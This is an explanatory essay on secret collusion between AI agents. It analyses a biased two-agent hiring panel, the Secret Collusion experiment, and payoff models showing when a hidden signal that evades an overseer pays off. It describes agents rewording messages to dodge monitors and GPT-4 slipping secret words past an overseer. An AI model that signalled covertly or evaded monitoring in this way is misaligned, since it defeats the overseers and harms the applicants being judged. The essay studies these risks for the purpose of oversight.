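# Hidden coordination between AI agents rewarded for unanimous decisions under a shared bias

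## Coordination, shared error and collusion

Collusion between AI agents is coordination that serves the agents' aims against the intent of the system's designer. The idea comes from economics and law, where the standard example is firms jointly keeping prices high at their customers' expense. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) extends the term to any unwanted cooperation between AI systems, including systems whose interests were always the same.

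Hidden coordination could arise in group decisions, among other places. Suppose several agents earn a reward only if they all vote the same way, and training on the same skewed examples has given them the same prejudice. They can then easily agree by voting in line with it. The worry is that an agent holding a fact relevant to the prejudice, which it is not supposed to use, could do better by hinting at that fact to the others. A unanimous biased vote is poor evidence of this, because agents can reach one without hinting.

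### Two agents, half a file each

An employer has two AI agents screen job applicants, two applicants at a time. The education agent reads where and what each applicant studied, and the work-history agent reads which jobs each has held. The agents exchange a few messages, and then each votes for one applicant. Both agents receive a reward if their votes match and a penalty if they differ. This is called a unanimity reward. The example simplifies a panel that Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues (2024) built from real models in *Secret Collusion among AI Agents*.

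A language model is a program that continues a text, one fragment at a time, in a way its training has made likely. It becomes an agent when someone gives it a task in which it receives information, sends messages and makes decisions. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar et al., 2026) uses the textbook definition of an agent as an autonomous entity that perceives an environment and acts to achieve goals. The goal can be just a line in the instructions.

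Private information is information that one agent on a team has and another does not. In the usual example, a used-car seller knows more about the car than the buyer does and profits from keeping quiet. The hiring panel is different because both agents gain from agreeing, so neither has a reason to withhold its half of the file. Any fact that stays private does so because of the employer's rules.

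Motwani and colleagues call what an agent finds in its prompt local knowledge, and what its parameters (the numbers inside the model that training adjusts) contain global knowledge. The applicant's university is local knowledge that only the education agent has, while a bias learned in training is global knowledge that both agents have. An employer can read the prompts, but working out what the parameters contain is much harder.

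Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on narrower material. Supervised fine-tuning uses examples with answers and adjusts the model's parameters until its own answers resemble them. Reinforcement learning uses a reward, which is a number, instead of example answers. The model produces outputs, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely, whether or not the designer had them in mind. A prompt can also announce a reward without any training. The parameters then stay the same, and any effect comes from how the model responds to the announcement.

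Suppose a model learns from old job applications, each with the employer's decision, and every graduate of one university (call it Northfield) was accepted. The model will reproduce those decisions better if it links Northfield to acceptance, and nothing in the data marks that link as unfair or irrelevant. *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (Iso, Pezeshkpour and colleagues, 2025) describes a real case in which Amazon trained a hiring tool on records from male-dominated technical jobs, and the tool marked down résumés that contained the word "women". Amazon later dropped the tool.

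Universities can bias language models too. Iso and colleagues swapped the names and colleges on résumés and had twelve models rate each applicant's fit for a job from 1 to 10. College effects were more widespread than effects of gender or race. For Llama 3.1 they appeared in 40% of occupations, up from 20% for the model before it, while GPT-4o showed almost none. These models are old, so the figures are weak evidence of how strong the bias is in current ones.

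The setup also includes an overseer, a person or model that reads the agents' messages and can penalise them. Here the employer has ruled out the university as a criterion, and the overseer penalises any mention of it.

### Five ways to reach the same biased vote

Both agents vote for the Northfield graduate, although the other applicant was better. What happened between them?

Two agents with a shared bias can make the same error without coordinating, provided that each can see what triggers it. If each agent reads half of a job applicant's file, for example, one could infer the applicant's age from a graduation date and the other from the length of a career. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) had ten models from ten companies choose between pairs of applicants, with no contact among the models. They compared each model before and after post-training, the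 later training stages that include fine-tuning. The post-trained versions were 3.6% less likely to call back older applicants, and the shift against them appeared in eight of the ten models. The share of applicants rejected by at least nine of the ten models rose from 5.6% before post-training to 17.3% after it.

Most of that rise, however, came from post-trained models judging skills and experience more alike, which raised the correlation between their decisions far more than any shared prejudice did. Heavy agreement between models is therefore not enough to establish a shared bias, let alone collusion. Models' errors are also correlated. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly on one leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the one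 third expected by chance. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. On résumés, where errors were measured against human ratings, the errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies still correlated at about 0.65.

Northfield is a harder case than age because the work-history agent never sees the university. It can repeat the education agent's error on its own only if the job record contains a clue to the university, such as a local firm that recruits mostly from Northfield. Without such a clue, either the work-history agent gets the information from the education agent or the two agree for some other reason.

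Agents can also agree by following an empty convention, a rule that produces agreement without using any information about the case. One such rule is to always choose the applicant listed first, which models already tend to do. Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, gave 22 models pairs of CVs and found that most of them substantially favoured whichever candidate came first. *Fragile Preferences* (2025) reports a more varied pattern, though, in which models favour the first candidate when the options are strong, later ones when they are weak, and the middle one when there are three. Fine-tuning can worsen position bias. *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026) reports severe bias of this kind in models tuned directly on lists of candidates. An empty convention favours Northfield over many cases only if the order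 of the list does, for example because the employer sorts applications by university. If the list were shuffled, the convention would still produce unanimous votes, but a Northfield graduate would win about half of them.

The agents may also discuss the criterion openly. The education agent writes that one applicant went to Northfield, the work-history agent has learned the same association from the same data, and both vote accordingly. Anyone who reads the log can see why. If the employer allowed the criterion, the panel would just be doing its job badly, but this employer forbids it, so using it plainly breaks the rules and the overseer will catch it.

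A pretext is an acceptable reason given for a choice that was made for another reason. The education agent praises the applicant's coursework, though it would have praised the same coursework less from another university. The work-history agent takes the praise at face value and agrees. Models may well drift into giving pretexts when told to be fair. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026), a study of how identity cues on matched résumés shape models' hiring decisions, cites work by Hofmann and colleagues (2024) in which fairness instructions hid a bias at the surface level, so a model's wording can improve while its choices stay the same.

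The last case is the hidden signal, a message that conveys information to its recipient that an overseer cannot see in its plain content. The education agent's message looks like ordinary comment on the applicant, but the work-history agent votes as it would if the message had included the word "Northfield". From outside, this can look the same as a pretext. However, a pretext would persuade even a newcomer who had never seen the skewed data, because the stated reason is persuasive by itself, whereas a hidden signal works only on a recipient that shares the background needed to connect the message with the university.

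Of these, the hidden signal is clearly collusion, and the same error made independently is clearly not. Open discussion of a forbidden criterion is also collusion, even though nobody conceals anything. A pretext alone is not, because only one agent acts on the forbidden fact, and it misleads the other. An empty convention, such as picking the first name, may or may not be collusion. It is a shared defect if the agents already had the habit when they joined the panel, but if they adopted it to secure the reward and avoid judging anybody, they are coordinating against what the employer wanted.

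Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*. They require communication for collusion, including observation of another agent's past actions, and ideally also that the harmful act would not have occurred without it. If the messages were removed, an independent error or an inherited habit would remain, while the effects of open discussion, a pretext or a hidden signal would disappear. Because rerunning the agents without messages is often impossible, their working definition requires only a correlation between the messages and the act.

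### A broken rule or a measured loss

According to Motwani and colleagues, agents collude when they coordinate "in ways that deviate from the system designer's intended rules", and they collude secretly when they do so through hidden channels that look innocuous. Ren and colleagues (2025), in *When Autonomy Goes Rogue*, use nearly the same wording but make secrecy part of the definition of collusion, so the open breach on the hiring panel would no longer count. They also count tacit coordination, which can arise from shared incentives without direct communication, so their definition would cover an empty convention that Rose and colleagues might exclude.

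Nakamura and colleagues want something an auditor can measure. In words, their definition has a coalition of agents coordinating to steer the system towards outcomes misaligned with its intended objective. The formal version asks how much of that objective the coalition has cost. When the coalition is the whole panel, it reduces to

$$F_n(\mathbf{x}^*) - F_n(\tilde{\mathbf{x}}) \ge \Delta$$

where $F_n$ is the intended ("nominal") objective, $\mathbf{x}^*$ the best set of decisions, $\tilde{\mathbf{x}}$ the decisions the agents actually took, and $\Delta$ a threshold above zero. Because nobody knows the best decisions in most practical settings, Nakamura and colleagues let $\mathbf{x}^*$ stand for what the same system produces in normal operation, without collusion.

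In an invented example, the panel judges 100 pairs of applicants. Each pair includes one Northfield graduate, who is the better applicant in 50 of them. The employer's objective is the number of pairs in which the panel picks the better applicant. Without a hidden signal, the panel gets 70 right and picks the Northfield graduate 50 times. With a signal, it picks the Northfield graduate every time and gets 50 right. The signal reduces the number of correct picks by 20, so the panel is collusive for any threshold up to 20.

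But employers seldom know who would have been the better hire. Suppose this employer instead scores the panel by agreement with its own past decisions, which always favored Northfield. The panel without a signal now scores 50 and the panel with one scores 100. The loss is minus 50, so by the formula there is no collusion at any threshold, although the messages and votes haven't changed. By the rule-based definition, the agents colluded in both cases, because they were never allowed to use the university. Motwani and colleagues add that collusion "thereby" compromises the system's objectives, but that doesn't follow when the objective is biased, since here breaking the rule raises the score.

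| How the vote came about | Rule-based definition (Motwani and colleagues), university off limits | Loss formula (Nakamura and colleagues), objective: the better hire | Loss formula, objective: match past decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same error made independently | No, nothing was coordinated | Loss, unless the baseline has the same bias | No loss |
| Empty convention | Only if the agents adopted it to secure the reward | Loss | Loss, unless list order favours Northfield |
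| Open discussion | Yes, but not secret | Loss | No loss |
| Pretext | Doubtful, only one agent departs from the rules | Loss | No loss |
| Hidden signal | Yes, secret collusion | Loss | No loss |

The loss formula alone barely distinguishes the five cases, because it measures only damage. Separating them depends mostly on the word "coordinating" in the prose definition. The loss also depends on the baseline. If the baseline is a perfect panel that gets all 100 pairs right, even the panel without a signal has a loss of 30 and would count as collusive at a threshold of 20. If the baseline is normal operation, a prejudice that both agents always had adds no loss, because the baseline already includes it.

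An honest panel can also fail the loss test if one agent talks the other into a mistake, even though neither has broken a rule. A covert coalition, which Nakamura and colleagues themselves consider, can pass the test while misbehaving, because it serves its own members but leaves the joint reward unchanged. For such coalitions they can instead use coalition advantage, which compares how members and non-members fare. This measure can't be used on a panel of two, because there are no non-members.

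The rule-based definition also has a weakness, because it requires knowing what the designer intended. An employer who never thought about universities has no intended rule about them. It is still the better definition for the hiring panel, because the hidden signal is worrying precisely when the official score rewards it. The loss formula is useful where the objective is sound and the auditor can compute it.

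### Collusion without intent to deceive

Neither definition requires that the agents meant to deceive anyone. Nakamura and colleagues infer collusion "from behavior rather than intent", and Motwani and colleagues write that secret collusion need not depend on exotic assumptions about intent, because optimisation can produce it. If coordinating raises the reward and only detected coordination brings a penalty, then concealed coordination scores highest and training favours it. On the hiring panel, messages that name the university draw penalties and become rarer, while a phrase that happens to go with Northfield applicants and bring the votes together draws a reward and becomes more common. None of this requires a plan or anything like a wish to fool the overseer, so the "aim" in the definition of collusion can simply be the outcome that the reward favours.

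Another reason to leave intent out is that nobody knows how to establish it. Hammond and colleagues think it may be hard to say that simpler systems, such as trading algorithms, intend to collude. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026), a legal analysis, suggests that it may be impossible to ascribe intent in the traditional sense to AI agents. Foxabbott and colleagues (2023) dropped secrecy and intent from their definition, arguing that the harm is the same without them. They still required that the colluders benefit and the victims lose.

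Rose and colleagues object that this reintroduces intent, because it assumes that each agent has a known utility (a consistent measure of what is good for it), which language models may lack. They look only at actions and let an outside party, such as the platform's operator, decide which are harmful. That suits the hiring panel, where the person who loses is an applicant rather than one of the agents. But it also leaves the difficult judgment about harm to the operator, who may be the source of the skewed data.

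## The hiring-panel experiment

In *Secret Collusion Among Generative AI Agents*, the first version of their paper, Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues (2024) explain the danger with a thought experiment about job applicants. They try a similar case on real models in an appendix.

In the thought experiment, two agents evaluate a candidate in writing, one working from the job application and the other from an interview transcript. The evaluation should reflect the candidate's suitability, not sensitive attributes such as gender or ethnicity, so a human checks the text for any mention of those attributes before using it. If the historical data are biased, so that the agents score better on suitability by using a sensitive attribute, they do best by using it and hiding it, because the check catches only visible use. The two agents gain and lose together, which makes this a game of common interest.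 Motwani and colleagues use the example to argue that collusion can be a worry outside the markets where economists usually study it.

This example illustrates a badly specified goal well, but it hardly needs two agents. An application or an interview can easily reveal a candidate's gender, so either agent could find a pretext to mark the candidate up or down without signaling to the other. The experiment in the appendix fixes this by giving the relevant fact to only one agent and making both agents' rewards depend on their agreeing.

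### How the panel worked

Motwani and colleagues fine-tuned two GPT-3.5-Turbo models on the same records. Each record listed a candidate's university and work experience, along with a decision to accept or reject the candidate. Every candidate from one university received the same decision. The paper does not specify whether that decision was acceptance or rejection, but either would teach the models a bias. A model that has learned to reject that university's graduates will prefer the other applicant.

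Both models saw whole records during training, so both could learn how the university related to the outcome. In the test, they received two similar applications, chosen at random and each split into an academic half and a professional half. According to Motwani and colleagues, the two halves do not correlate, so the job record gave no clue about the university, and only the education agent knew it.

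The agents then exchanged messages and voted under a unanimity reward, which was negative for both if they failed to agree.

Motwani and colleagues write that they also combined the biased training set with "prompts that promote secret communication without explicit mention". They do not print those prompts in the appendix, so readers cannot judge how strongly the wording pushed the agents towards secrecy.

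### A motive, but no hidden signal

Motwani and colleagues first ran the panel without an overseer. They expected the education agent to have an incentive to convey the university indirectly, and they report that their tests confirmed this.

That result is a little odd, because nobody was reading the messages and the education agent could have named the university directly. Perhaps the prompts led it to avoid doing so. Or perhaps "indirectly" means only that the work-history agent learned the university from a message instead of from the file, in which case the agents were discussing the criterion openly. The appendix contains no transcript that would settle this.

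Motwani and colleagues then added an overseer, another model that penalised the agents if it detected bias or any mention of a specific university or company. Agents aware of the monitoring changed their wording to avoid the penalties. The researchers treat this as evasion, but some of it may have been compliance with the rules. An agent that stops naming universities because the rules forbid it has done what the employer wanted, unless the information still reaches its partner by another route. A work-history agent can hardly describe a career without naming employers, so the ban on company names would have forced it to change its messages even if it had no bias to hide.

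The last step tested whether the education agent could still pass on information about the university without the overseer detecting it. The agent needed to convey only one bit, the answer to a yes-or-no question. Motwani and colleagues rewarded the agents for unanimous decisions to see whether they would learn to do this, but the agents failed. The researchers write that GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and models of similar size "lack the capability to perform this final step", although they add that the models could identify biases in their training data and understood the need to alter their outputs.

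If the report is right, the hiring-panel experiment showed that an agent will pass along a biased attribute when unmonitored and reword its messages when monitored. The experiment raised the problem of hidden signals but did not produce one.

### Results without numbers

Motwani and colleagues give no success rates for any of these steps, no number of trials and no control conditions. They refer readers to their code for further details and the models' outputs. In the main text they describe the studies in this appendix as qualitative. A September 2024 blog post by the same team, *Secret Collusion*, repeats the account almost word for word and adds no figures. The final version of the paper appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, with a required checklist about the whole paper. Motwani and colleagues answered "No" to the question about error bars or other information on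 statistical significance.

More trials make it easier to tell whether the work-history agent is guessing. Suppose that each pair contained one Northfield graduate, and that after reading the messages the agent chose that applicant in 7 pairs out of 10. An agent that guessed would do at least that well about 17% of the time. It would choose the Northfield graduate in at least 70 pairs out of 100 less than 0.01% of the time, so guessing would be a very poor explanation of that result.

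Some pairs may not have included a Northfield graduate. If a fifth of all applicants went there and the pairs were random, only 32% of pairs would include exactly one. In the other pairs, the university could not help the agents choose, so they would have no useful bit to send. Any success rate would have to exclude those pairs.

It would also need a good measure of signalling, such as how often the work-history agent votes in line with the bias when it receives messages, compared with when it receives none. The share of unanimous votes is a bad measure because an empty convention can make every vote unanimous.

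Motwani and colleagues also don't report whether the fine-tuning worked. Each training record paired one applicant with a decision, but the panel had to compare two applicants and write messages about them. A model could learn the first task without carrying the bias over to the second. Testing each model alone, with the university visible, would have shown whether it had the bias before the panel experiment tested whether the model would hint at it.

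A failed test is also not enough to support the claim that the models lacked the capability. In another test in the same paper, Motwani and colleagues told one copy of a model to pass a secret word to another copy while an overseer tried to discover it. The copies shared background information that the overseer lacked. GPT-4 got the word past the overseer about 26% of the time. A word takes more than one bit, so GPT-4 could sometimes do something like the final step when it had clear instructions and some shared background. On the hiring panel, it may have lacked the instructions or a good enough reason to try.

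GPT-4's place on the panel is puzzling because Motwani and colleagues describe fine-tuning only the GPT-3.5-Turbo models on the skewed records, yet list GPT-4 among the models that failed. If GPT-4 was not fine-tuned on those records, it lacked the shared bias that was supposed to make the hint worth sending.

### A trained reward or an announced one

Motwani and colleagues do not make clear whether they used the reward to change the models' parameters or only described it to the models. Their title for the experiment, "Secret Communication Optimization Pressure", and their question whether the models "would learn" to send the bit both suggest training, but they give no training method or number of training rounds.

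When OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to fine-tuning in 2023, it offered customers supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning, the most natural method. Its announcement, *GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuning and API updates*, promised fine-tuning for GPT-4 later that year.

Motwani and colleagues had a workaround for closed models, which they call pseudo-reinforcement learning. The models play a series of rounds, and the experimenters write the reward for each round into the conversation. The experimenters then fine-tune the models on the run with the highest reward, which changes the models' parameters. Motwani and colleagues used this method in the same appendix for a small game in which two models had to match colours with names, but they do not say that they used it for the hiring panel.

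The reward could have taken at least three forms: a sentence in the prompt, a running score that the models saw, or a signal for further fine-tuning. *Secret Collusion* distinguishes pressure that acts through the prompt from pressure that acts on the parameters, but does not place the hiring panel in either category. Because training agents together without a monitor before deployment can produce messages that no longer resemble ordinary language, the paper leaves out results for agents trained that way, so the panel presumably did not go through such training.

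How much the failure shows depends on whether the reward changed the model's parameters. If the reward was only announced, GPT-3.5-Turbo had to invent a hidden signal on the spot, with an overseer reading every message, after being told in a few lines of text that agreement would be rewarded. Few people would expect a 2023 model to do that, so its failure would be almost no evidence about what training could produce. If the reward did change the parameters, the failure is more informative, but how much more depends on how long the training ran.

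### What each ingredient contributes

The file is split, and only the education agent sees the university, so it has information to pass to the other agent. If both agents saw the university, they could each vote based on it, and their votes would match without any communication.

The skewed data make the university worth mentioning, when it would otherwise be an ordinary detail on a CV. They also give the agents a shared understanding of why Northfield matters, so the education agent only has to convey which applicant went there.

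The education agent's reward depends on its partner's vote because the agents are rewarded for unanimity. If it were rewarded only for its own vote, it could choose the Northfield graduate without signaling to its partner. But every kind of agreement earns the same reward, so whether a hidden signal would earn the agents more depends on the payoffs.

The overseer gives the agents a reason to hide their coordination. Without an overseer, speaking plainly would be easier and more reliable. What counts as hidden also depends on the overseer, because a vague hint might get past a weak model but not a strong one. Motwani and colleagues do not identify the model that oversaw the panel, which makes "undetectable" hard to interpret.

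This is a sensible account of how the parts of the setup work together, but the experiment tested little of it. Motwani and colleagues report results with and without the overseer, but report no such comparison for the other parts. Separating the effects of those parts would require more versions of the panel, each with one thing changed.

| Control | Change to the panel | Result that would support the account | Result that would count against it |
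|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased data | Fine-tune both agents on records in which the university has no bearing on the decision | The education agent stops hinting at the university | It hints just as often, so the skewed data are not the cause |
| No unanimity rule | Reward each agent for its own vote, whatever the other does | Hints become rarer | Hints stay as common, perhaps because models share what they know whenever they can talk |
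| Both agents informed | Show the university to both | Hints disappear and the votes still follow the bias | Hints continue although they tell the partner nothing new |
| Neutral prompts | Remove the wording that promotes secret communication | The education agent still hints | Hints disappear, so the prompts produced the effect |

The version with both agents informed also shows how often the panel follows the bias when the work-history agent knows the university for certain, which is about the most that a perfect signal could achieve. A panel without messages provides the baseline. If the work-history agent votes with the bias in 50 pairs out of 100 without messages and in 90 when it sees the university itself, then a result of 55 with messages means that the messages had little effect, and 85 means that they had nearly as much effect as seeing the university. Even 85 would not prove a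 hidden signal, because a persuasive pretext could have the same effect.

In the version with unbiased data, it would be safer to use a university with an invented name. The résumé tests by Iso and colleagues showed that language models can be biased for or against real universities before any fine-tuning, so a model fine-tuned on balanced records might still favour a famous one.

Motwani and colleagues did make comparisons of this kind for a different test in the same paper. They gave GPT-4 the role of a financial adviser with confidential information and told it not to share that information. GPT-4 hinted at it anyway when its instructions indicated that the user had background information the overseer lacked, and also when they removed the overseer from the instructions. It held back when they told it that the overseer could see everything. Because they changed one line at a time, they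 could argue that GPT-4's behavior depended on whether it had grounds to expect detection. They report no such comparisons for the hiring panel.

### Models that no longer run

Motwani and colleagues concluded from their results as a whole that monitoring combined with standard security measures would probably contain the risk from the models of the time. They also called for continued testing, because GPT-4 had done much better than earlier models on some of the skills that secret communication requires.

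Outside researchers can no longer repeat the experiment on the original models because OpenAI has shut them down. OpenAI's retirement schedule, *Deprecations*, set 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4 and the fine-tuned versions of both. An independent tracker, endoflife.date's *OpenAI API models*, lists GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 as having ended on that day. The experiment's negative result is also weak evidence of what current models can do.

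Repeating it on OpenAI's newer models would also be difficult, because the company is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service. It stopped accepting new organisations in May 2026, and existing customers will not be able to start new fine-tuning jobs from 6 January 2027. The practical choice is an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and train. This would also improve the experiment, because researchers could train the parameters directly with the unanimity reward and report exactly how they did it. The software that Motwani and colleagues released with their paper already includes reward-based training for such models.

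## When a hidden signal pays

The hiring panel did not produce a hidden signal, but more capable agents might, if a signal earned them more than their other options. The argument that it would has five premises:

1. The employer rewards the agents for agreeing.
2. One agent has a fact that matters to the score, and its partner does not.
3. The overseer penalises open use of that fact.
4. The agent can convey the fact in a way that its partner picks up more reliably than the overseer does.
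5. Training or reasoning leads the agents to do so.

An employer could easily set up the reward for agreement and the penalty without foreseeing any trouble. The other premises are harder to satisfy. A fact can tempt a biased agent without affecting its score, the overseer may also understand a hint that is clear enough for the partner, and agents don't find every strategy that would increase their reward.

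### Goals and conditions

Motwani and colleagues give the argument a general form. They write an agent's payoff as

$$J = g + h$$

where $g$ measures how well the agents do at their goal and $h$ how well they keep to the conditions attached to it. On the hiring panel, the goal is a high score and the condition is to leave the university out of it. Open collusion raises $g$ but loses more in $h$ than it gains. Secret collusion raises $g$ just as much and escapes the loss in $h$, which gives the ordering

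$$J_{\text{secret}} > J_{\text{regular}} > J_{\text{open}}$$

This works only because $h$ is whatever the overseer enforces. If $h$ measured whether the agents had really used the forbidden fact, hiding it would not help them.

The ordering also describes an ideal case. The overseer will catch some hidden signals and the partner will misread others, so a real signal will do a little worse than open collusion on $g$ and a little worse than regular behaviour on $h$. It still pays if it gains more in $g$ than it loses in $h$:

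$$g_{\text{secret}} - g_{\text{regular}} > h_{\text{regular}} - h_{\text{secret}}$$

### A worked example

The numbers here are invented for illustration. Each pair of applicants contains one Northfield graduate, and only the education agent can see which one it is. Both agents get the same payoff, made up of three parts:

- They get +1 if their votes match and −1 if they differ.
- They get a bonus of 1 if they jointly choose the Northfield graduate, because the employer scores the panel against its past decisions, which always favoured Northfield.
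- They lose 2 if the overseer detects that they used the university.

Suppose the agents exchange no messages and have no convention. The education agent votes for the Northfield graduate and the work-history agent guesses. They agree half the time, so the +1s for agreeing and the −1s for disagreeing average out to 0. Whenever they agree, they have chosen the Northfield graduate, so the bonus adds 0.5 on average.

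The agents do much better with an arbitrary convention. If both always choose the first applicant on the list, they agree every time and earn 1. In a shuffled list, the first applicant is the Northfield graduate half the time, which adds 0.5 on average, for a total of 1.5.

Agents that name the university openly earn the full 2 points for agreement and the bonus. But the overseer always notices, and the penalty takes both points away.

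The agents also get the full 2 points with a hidden signal that the partner always understands. If the overseer detects the signal 10% of the time, the expected penalty is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, which leaves 1.8 points.

| What the agents do | Agreement | Bonus | Expected penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No message, no convention | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Empty convention | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Open mention of the university | 1 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
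| Hidden signal, always understood, detected 10% of the time | 1 | 1 | −0.2 | 1.8 |

So the hidden signal does better here, by 0.3. If the overseer detects the signal with probability $d$, the signal yields an expected reward of $2 - 2d$, which is more than the convention's 1.5 only if $d$ is below 25%.

The partner also has to understand it. Let $u$ be the share of pairs in which the work-history agent votes for the Northfield graduate after reading the message. In those pairs the agents earn 2, and in the rest their votes differ and they lose 1. With detection at 10%, the signal is worth

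$$2u - (1-u) - 0.2 = 3u - 1.2$$

This exceeds 1.5 only if $u$ is above 90%. Lucky guesses count towards $u$, so an agent that recognised the signal 80% of the time and guessed the rest of the time would just break even.

For any bonus $b$ and penalty $c$, the signal beats the convention if

$$\frac{b}{2} > dc + (1-u)(2+b)$$

The left side is only half the bonus because the convention yields the other half by chance. The right side is the expected penalty plus the loss from misunderstandings. In the example, one more misunderstanding per hundred pairs lowers the agents' reward by 0.03 per pair, and one more detection lowers it by 0.02. A signal too vague for the overseer to notice will therefore still fail if the partner often misses it.

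The incentive is also fairly small. In the previous section's random draw, a fifth of applicants came from Northfield, so 32% of pairs had exactly one Northfield graduate. The signal is useful only in those pairs, so it would earn the agents about 10 extra points per hundred pairs.

### Agreement alone does not reward the bias

If the bonus is zero, the left side of the inequality is zero and a hidden signal can never beat the convention. In that case, the convention earns 1 and the signal earns 0.8. Rewarding unanimity alone gives agents no reason to communicate the university, because any rule that makes them vote the same way is enough. They benefit from knowing the university only because of the bonus for matching the biased records.

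For the hiring-panel experiment, the appendix mentions no reward for matching the records. If there was none, the agents had little reason to send the hidden bit, and their failure to send it may have had nothing to do with ability. In the thought experiment about job applicants, by contrast, Motwani and colleagues assume that using the sensitive attribute improves the agents' score.

An honest panel that always agrees gets the same average reward as one that follows the empty convention of picking the first name on the list. Suppose that Northfield graduates are the better applicants in half the pairs, and that the agents always discuss the merits and settle on the better one. They get 1 for agreeing and the bonus half the time, for an average of 1.5. If discussion ever ends in disagreement, their average reward is lower than under the convention.

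If the employer instead pays the bonus for choosing the better applicant, the honest panel earns 2. A panel that signals the university perfectly and always votes for Northfield picks the better applicant half the time, so it earns 1.5 minus the expected penalty of 0.2, or 1.3. Signalling no longer pays, even though the agents are as biased as before and the overseer is no better.

There is one exception, because the comparison with the convention assumes that the agents can set their bias aside when it doesn't increase their payoff. Fine-tuning may have left the education agent unable to vote against a Northfield graduate. The work-history agent then has to find out which applicant is the graduate in order to agree, even if there is no bonus. A hidden signal would raise their payoff from 0 to 0.8, but the education agent could get the full 1 point by announcing its vote in advance, without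 mentioning the university.

### The partner and the overseer must react differently

If the overseer catches a hint exactly as often as the partner understands it, then $d = u$ and the signal is worth $3u - 1 - 2u = u - 1$, which is never more than zero. A hint is worth sending only if it is clearer to the partner than to the overseer, or if the overseer is more reluctant to act on it.

Pinker, Nowak and Lee, in *The logic of indirect speech* (2008), reach a similar result for a driver stopped by a traffic officer. The driver can stay silent and pay the ticket, offer a bribe outright or hint at one. A corrupt officer would accept an open bribe, while an honest one would arrest the driver for it. If honest and corrupt officers are equally likely to act on a remark at any given level of directness, hinting is never the best choice. The driver should offer the bribe outright if few enough officers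 are honest, and otherwise say nothing. Hinting is best when some remarks are direct enough for a corrupt officer to accept the bribe but too indirect for an honest one to make an arrest.

Every message the education agent sends reaches both its partner and the overseer, but it too needs a signal that only its partner understands. The shared bias could make this possible, because an outside overseer may not have learned why Northfield matters. An overseer fine-tuned on the same skewed records might understand the signal, but it would also have the bias.

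Pinker and colleagues also explain why an honest officer who understands the hint might still hesitate to act on it. Innocent drivers make the same remarks, and an officer who arrests one of them may face a charge of false arrest. An overseer has the same problem. Suppose that 50 messages out of 1,000 carry a hidden signal and another 200 contain similar wording for innocent reasons. If the overseer penalises the wording, four out of five penalties fall on innocent messages, but if it ignores the wording, all 50 signals get through. The detection rate in the worked example therefore depends partly on how many false alarms the employer will tolerate.

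Other models of hinting suggest that it can pay even when many hints fail. Smaldino, Flamson and McElreath (2015), in *Evolution of Cooperation Via Covert Signaling*, consider people who would like to be recognised by others similar to themselves without putting off everyone else. Overt signals reach everybody. Covert signals never register with dissimilar people, but similar people sometimes miss them. When people cannot choose whom they work with, covert signalling does better if

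$$\frac{1-s}{s} > \beta(1-\gamma)$$

where $s$ is the chance that another person is similar, $\beta$ is the extra benefit of being liked and $\gamma$ is the share of covert signals that similar people understand. If half the population is similar and $\beta$ is 2, covert signals win as long as similar people understand more than half of them.

That threshold is much lower than the 90% on the hiring panel. In the model by Smaldino and colleagues, a missed signal leaves the listener neutral, and the two people can still work together. On the panel, a missed signal splits the vote and loses the agents a point, when they could have agreed without a signal by following a convention.

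The same three researchers' later paper, *The Evolution of Covert Signaling* (2018), adds that covert signals help only if enough listeners stay neutral when they have received no clear signal. If everyone starts out hostile, ambiguity offers no protection. This condition applies well to AI agents too. An overseer that penalised every remark it could not verify would be a hostile listener, but it would also penalise a great deal of honest discussion.

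### Penalties that deter and penalties that displace

In the worked example, the penalty for naming the university does nothing to make the agents fairer. It makes open discussion unprofitable, and what the agents do next depends on how likely the overseer is to catch the alternative. Take a signal that the partner understands 90% of the time and the overseer detects 10% of the time, and vary the penalty:

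| Penalty | Open mention | Hidden signal | Empty convention | Best for the agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.8 | 1.68 | 1.5 | Open mention |
| 1 | 1 | 1.6 | 1.5 | Hidden signal |
| 3 | −1 | 1.4 | 1.5 | Empty convention |

With a penalty of 0.2, the agents gain nothing by hiding their signal. At a penalty of 1, they do better to hide it, and at 3 even a small risk of detection is enough to deter them. But if the overseer never detected the hidden signal, it would earn the agents 1.7 at any penalty, so a harsher penalty would have no effect.

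*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes sanctions in the same terms, as penalties meant to make the expected payoff of collusion lower than that of compliance. It also warns that aggressive sanctions can make agents too cautious to cooperate legitimately. In the panel example, if the overseer wrongly penalises 10% of honest discussions, deducting 2 from the payoff each time, the honest panel's average payoff drops from 1.5 to 1.3. The agents would then do better to stop talking and always pick the first applicant.

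People seem to switch to less obvious signals when the audience is hostile. In *Strategic identity signaling in heterogeneous networks* (van der Does, Galesic and colleagues, 2022), 481 politically engaged Americans chose tweets to share with an audience of ten, gaining money for each like and losing some for each dislike. Some tweets made their political side obvious and others were subtler. The researchers estimated that about 80% of either side would recognise an obvious tweet, while 60% of allies and 50% of opponents would recognise a subtle one. If a dislike costs as much as a like earns, subtle tweets are the better choice under their formula once opponents make up more than 40% of the audience. Halving the cost of a dislike raises that threshold to about 57%.

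As the number of opponents rose from one to nine, a larger proportion of the tweets participants shared were subtle. They also shared fewer tweets overall, so some of them dealt with the risk by saying less. Doubling the cost of a dislike had no significant effect, but at most 20 cents were at stake, so this is weak evidence that people ignore penalties.

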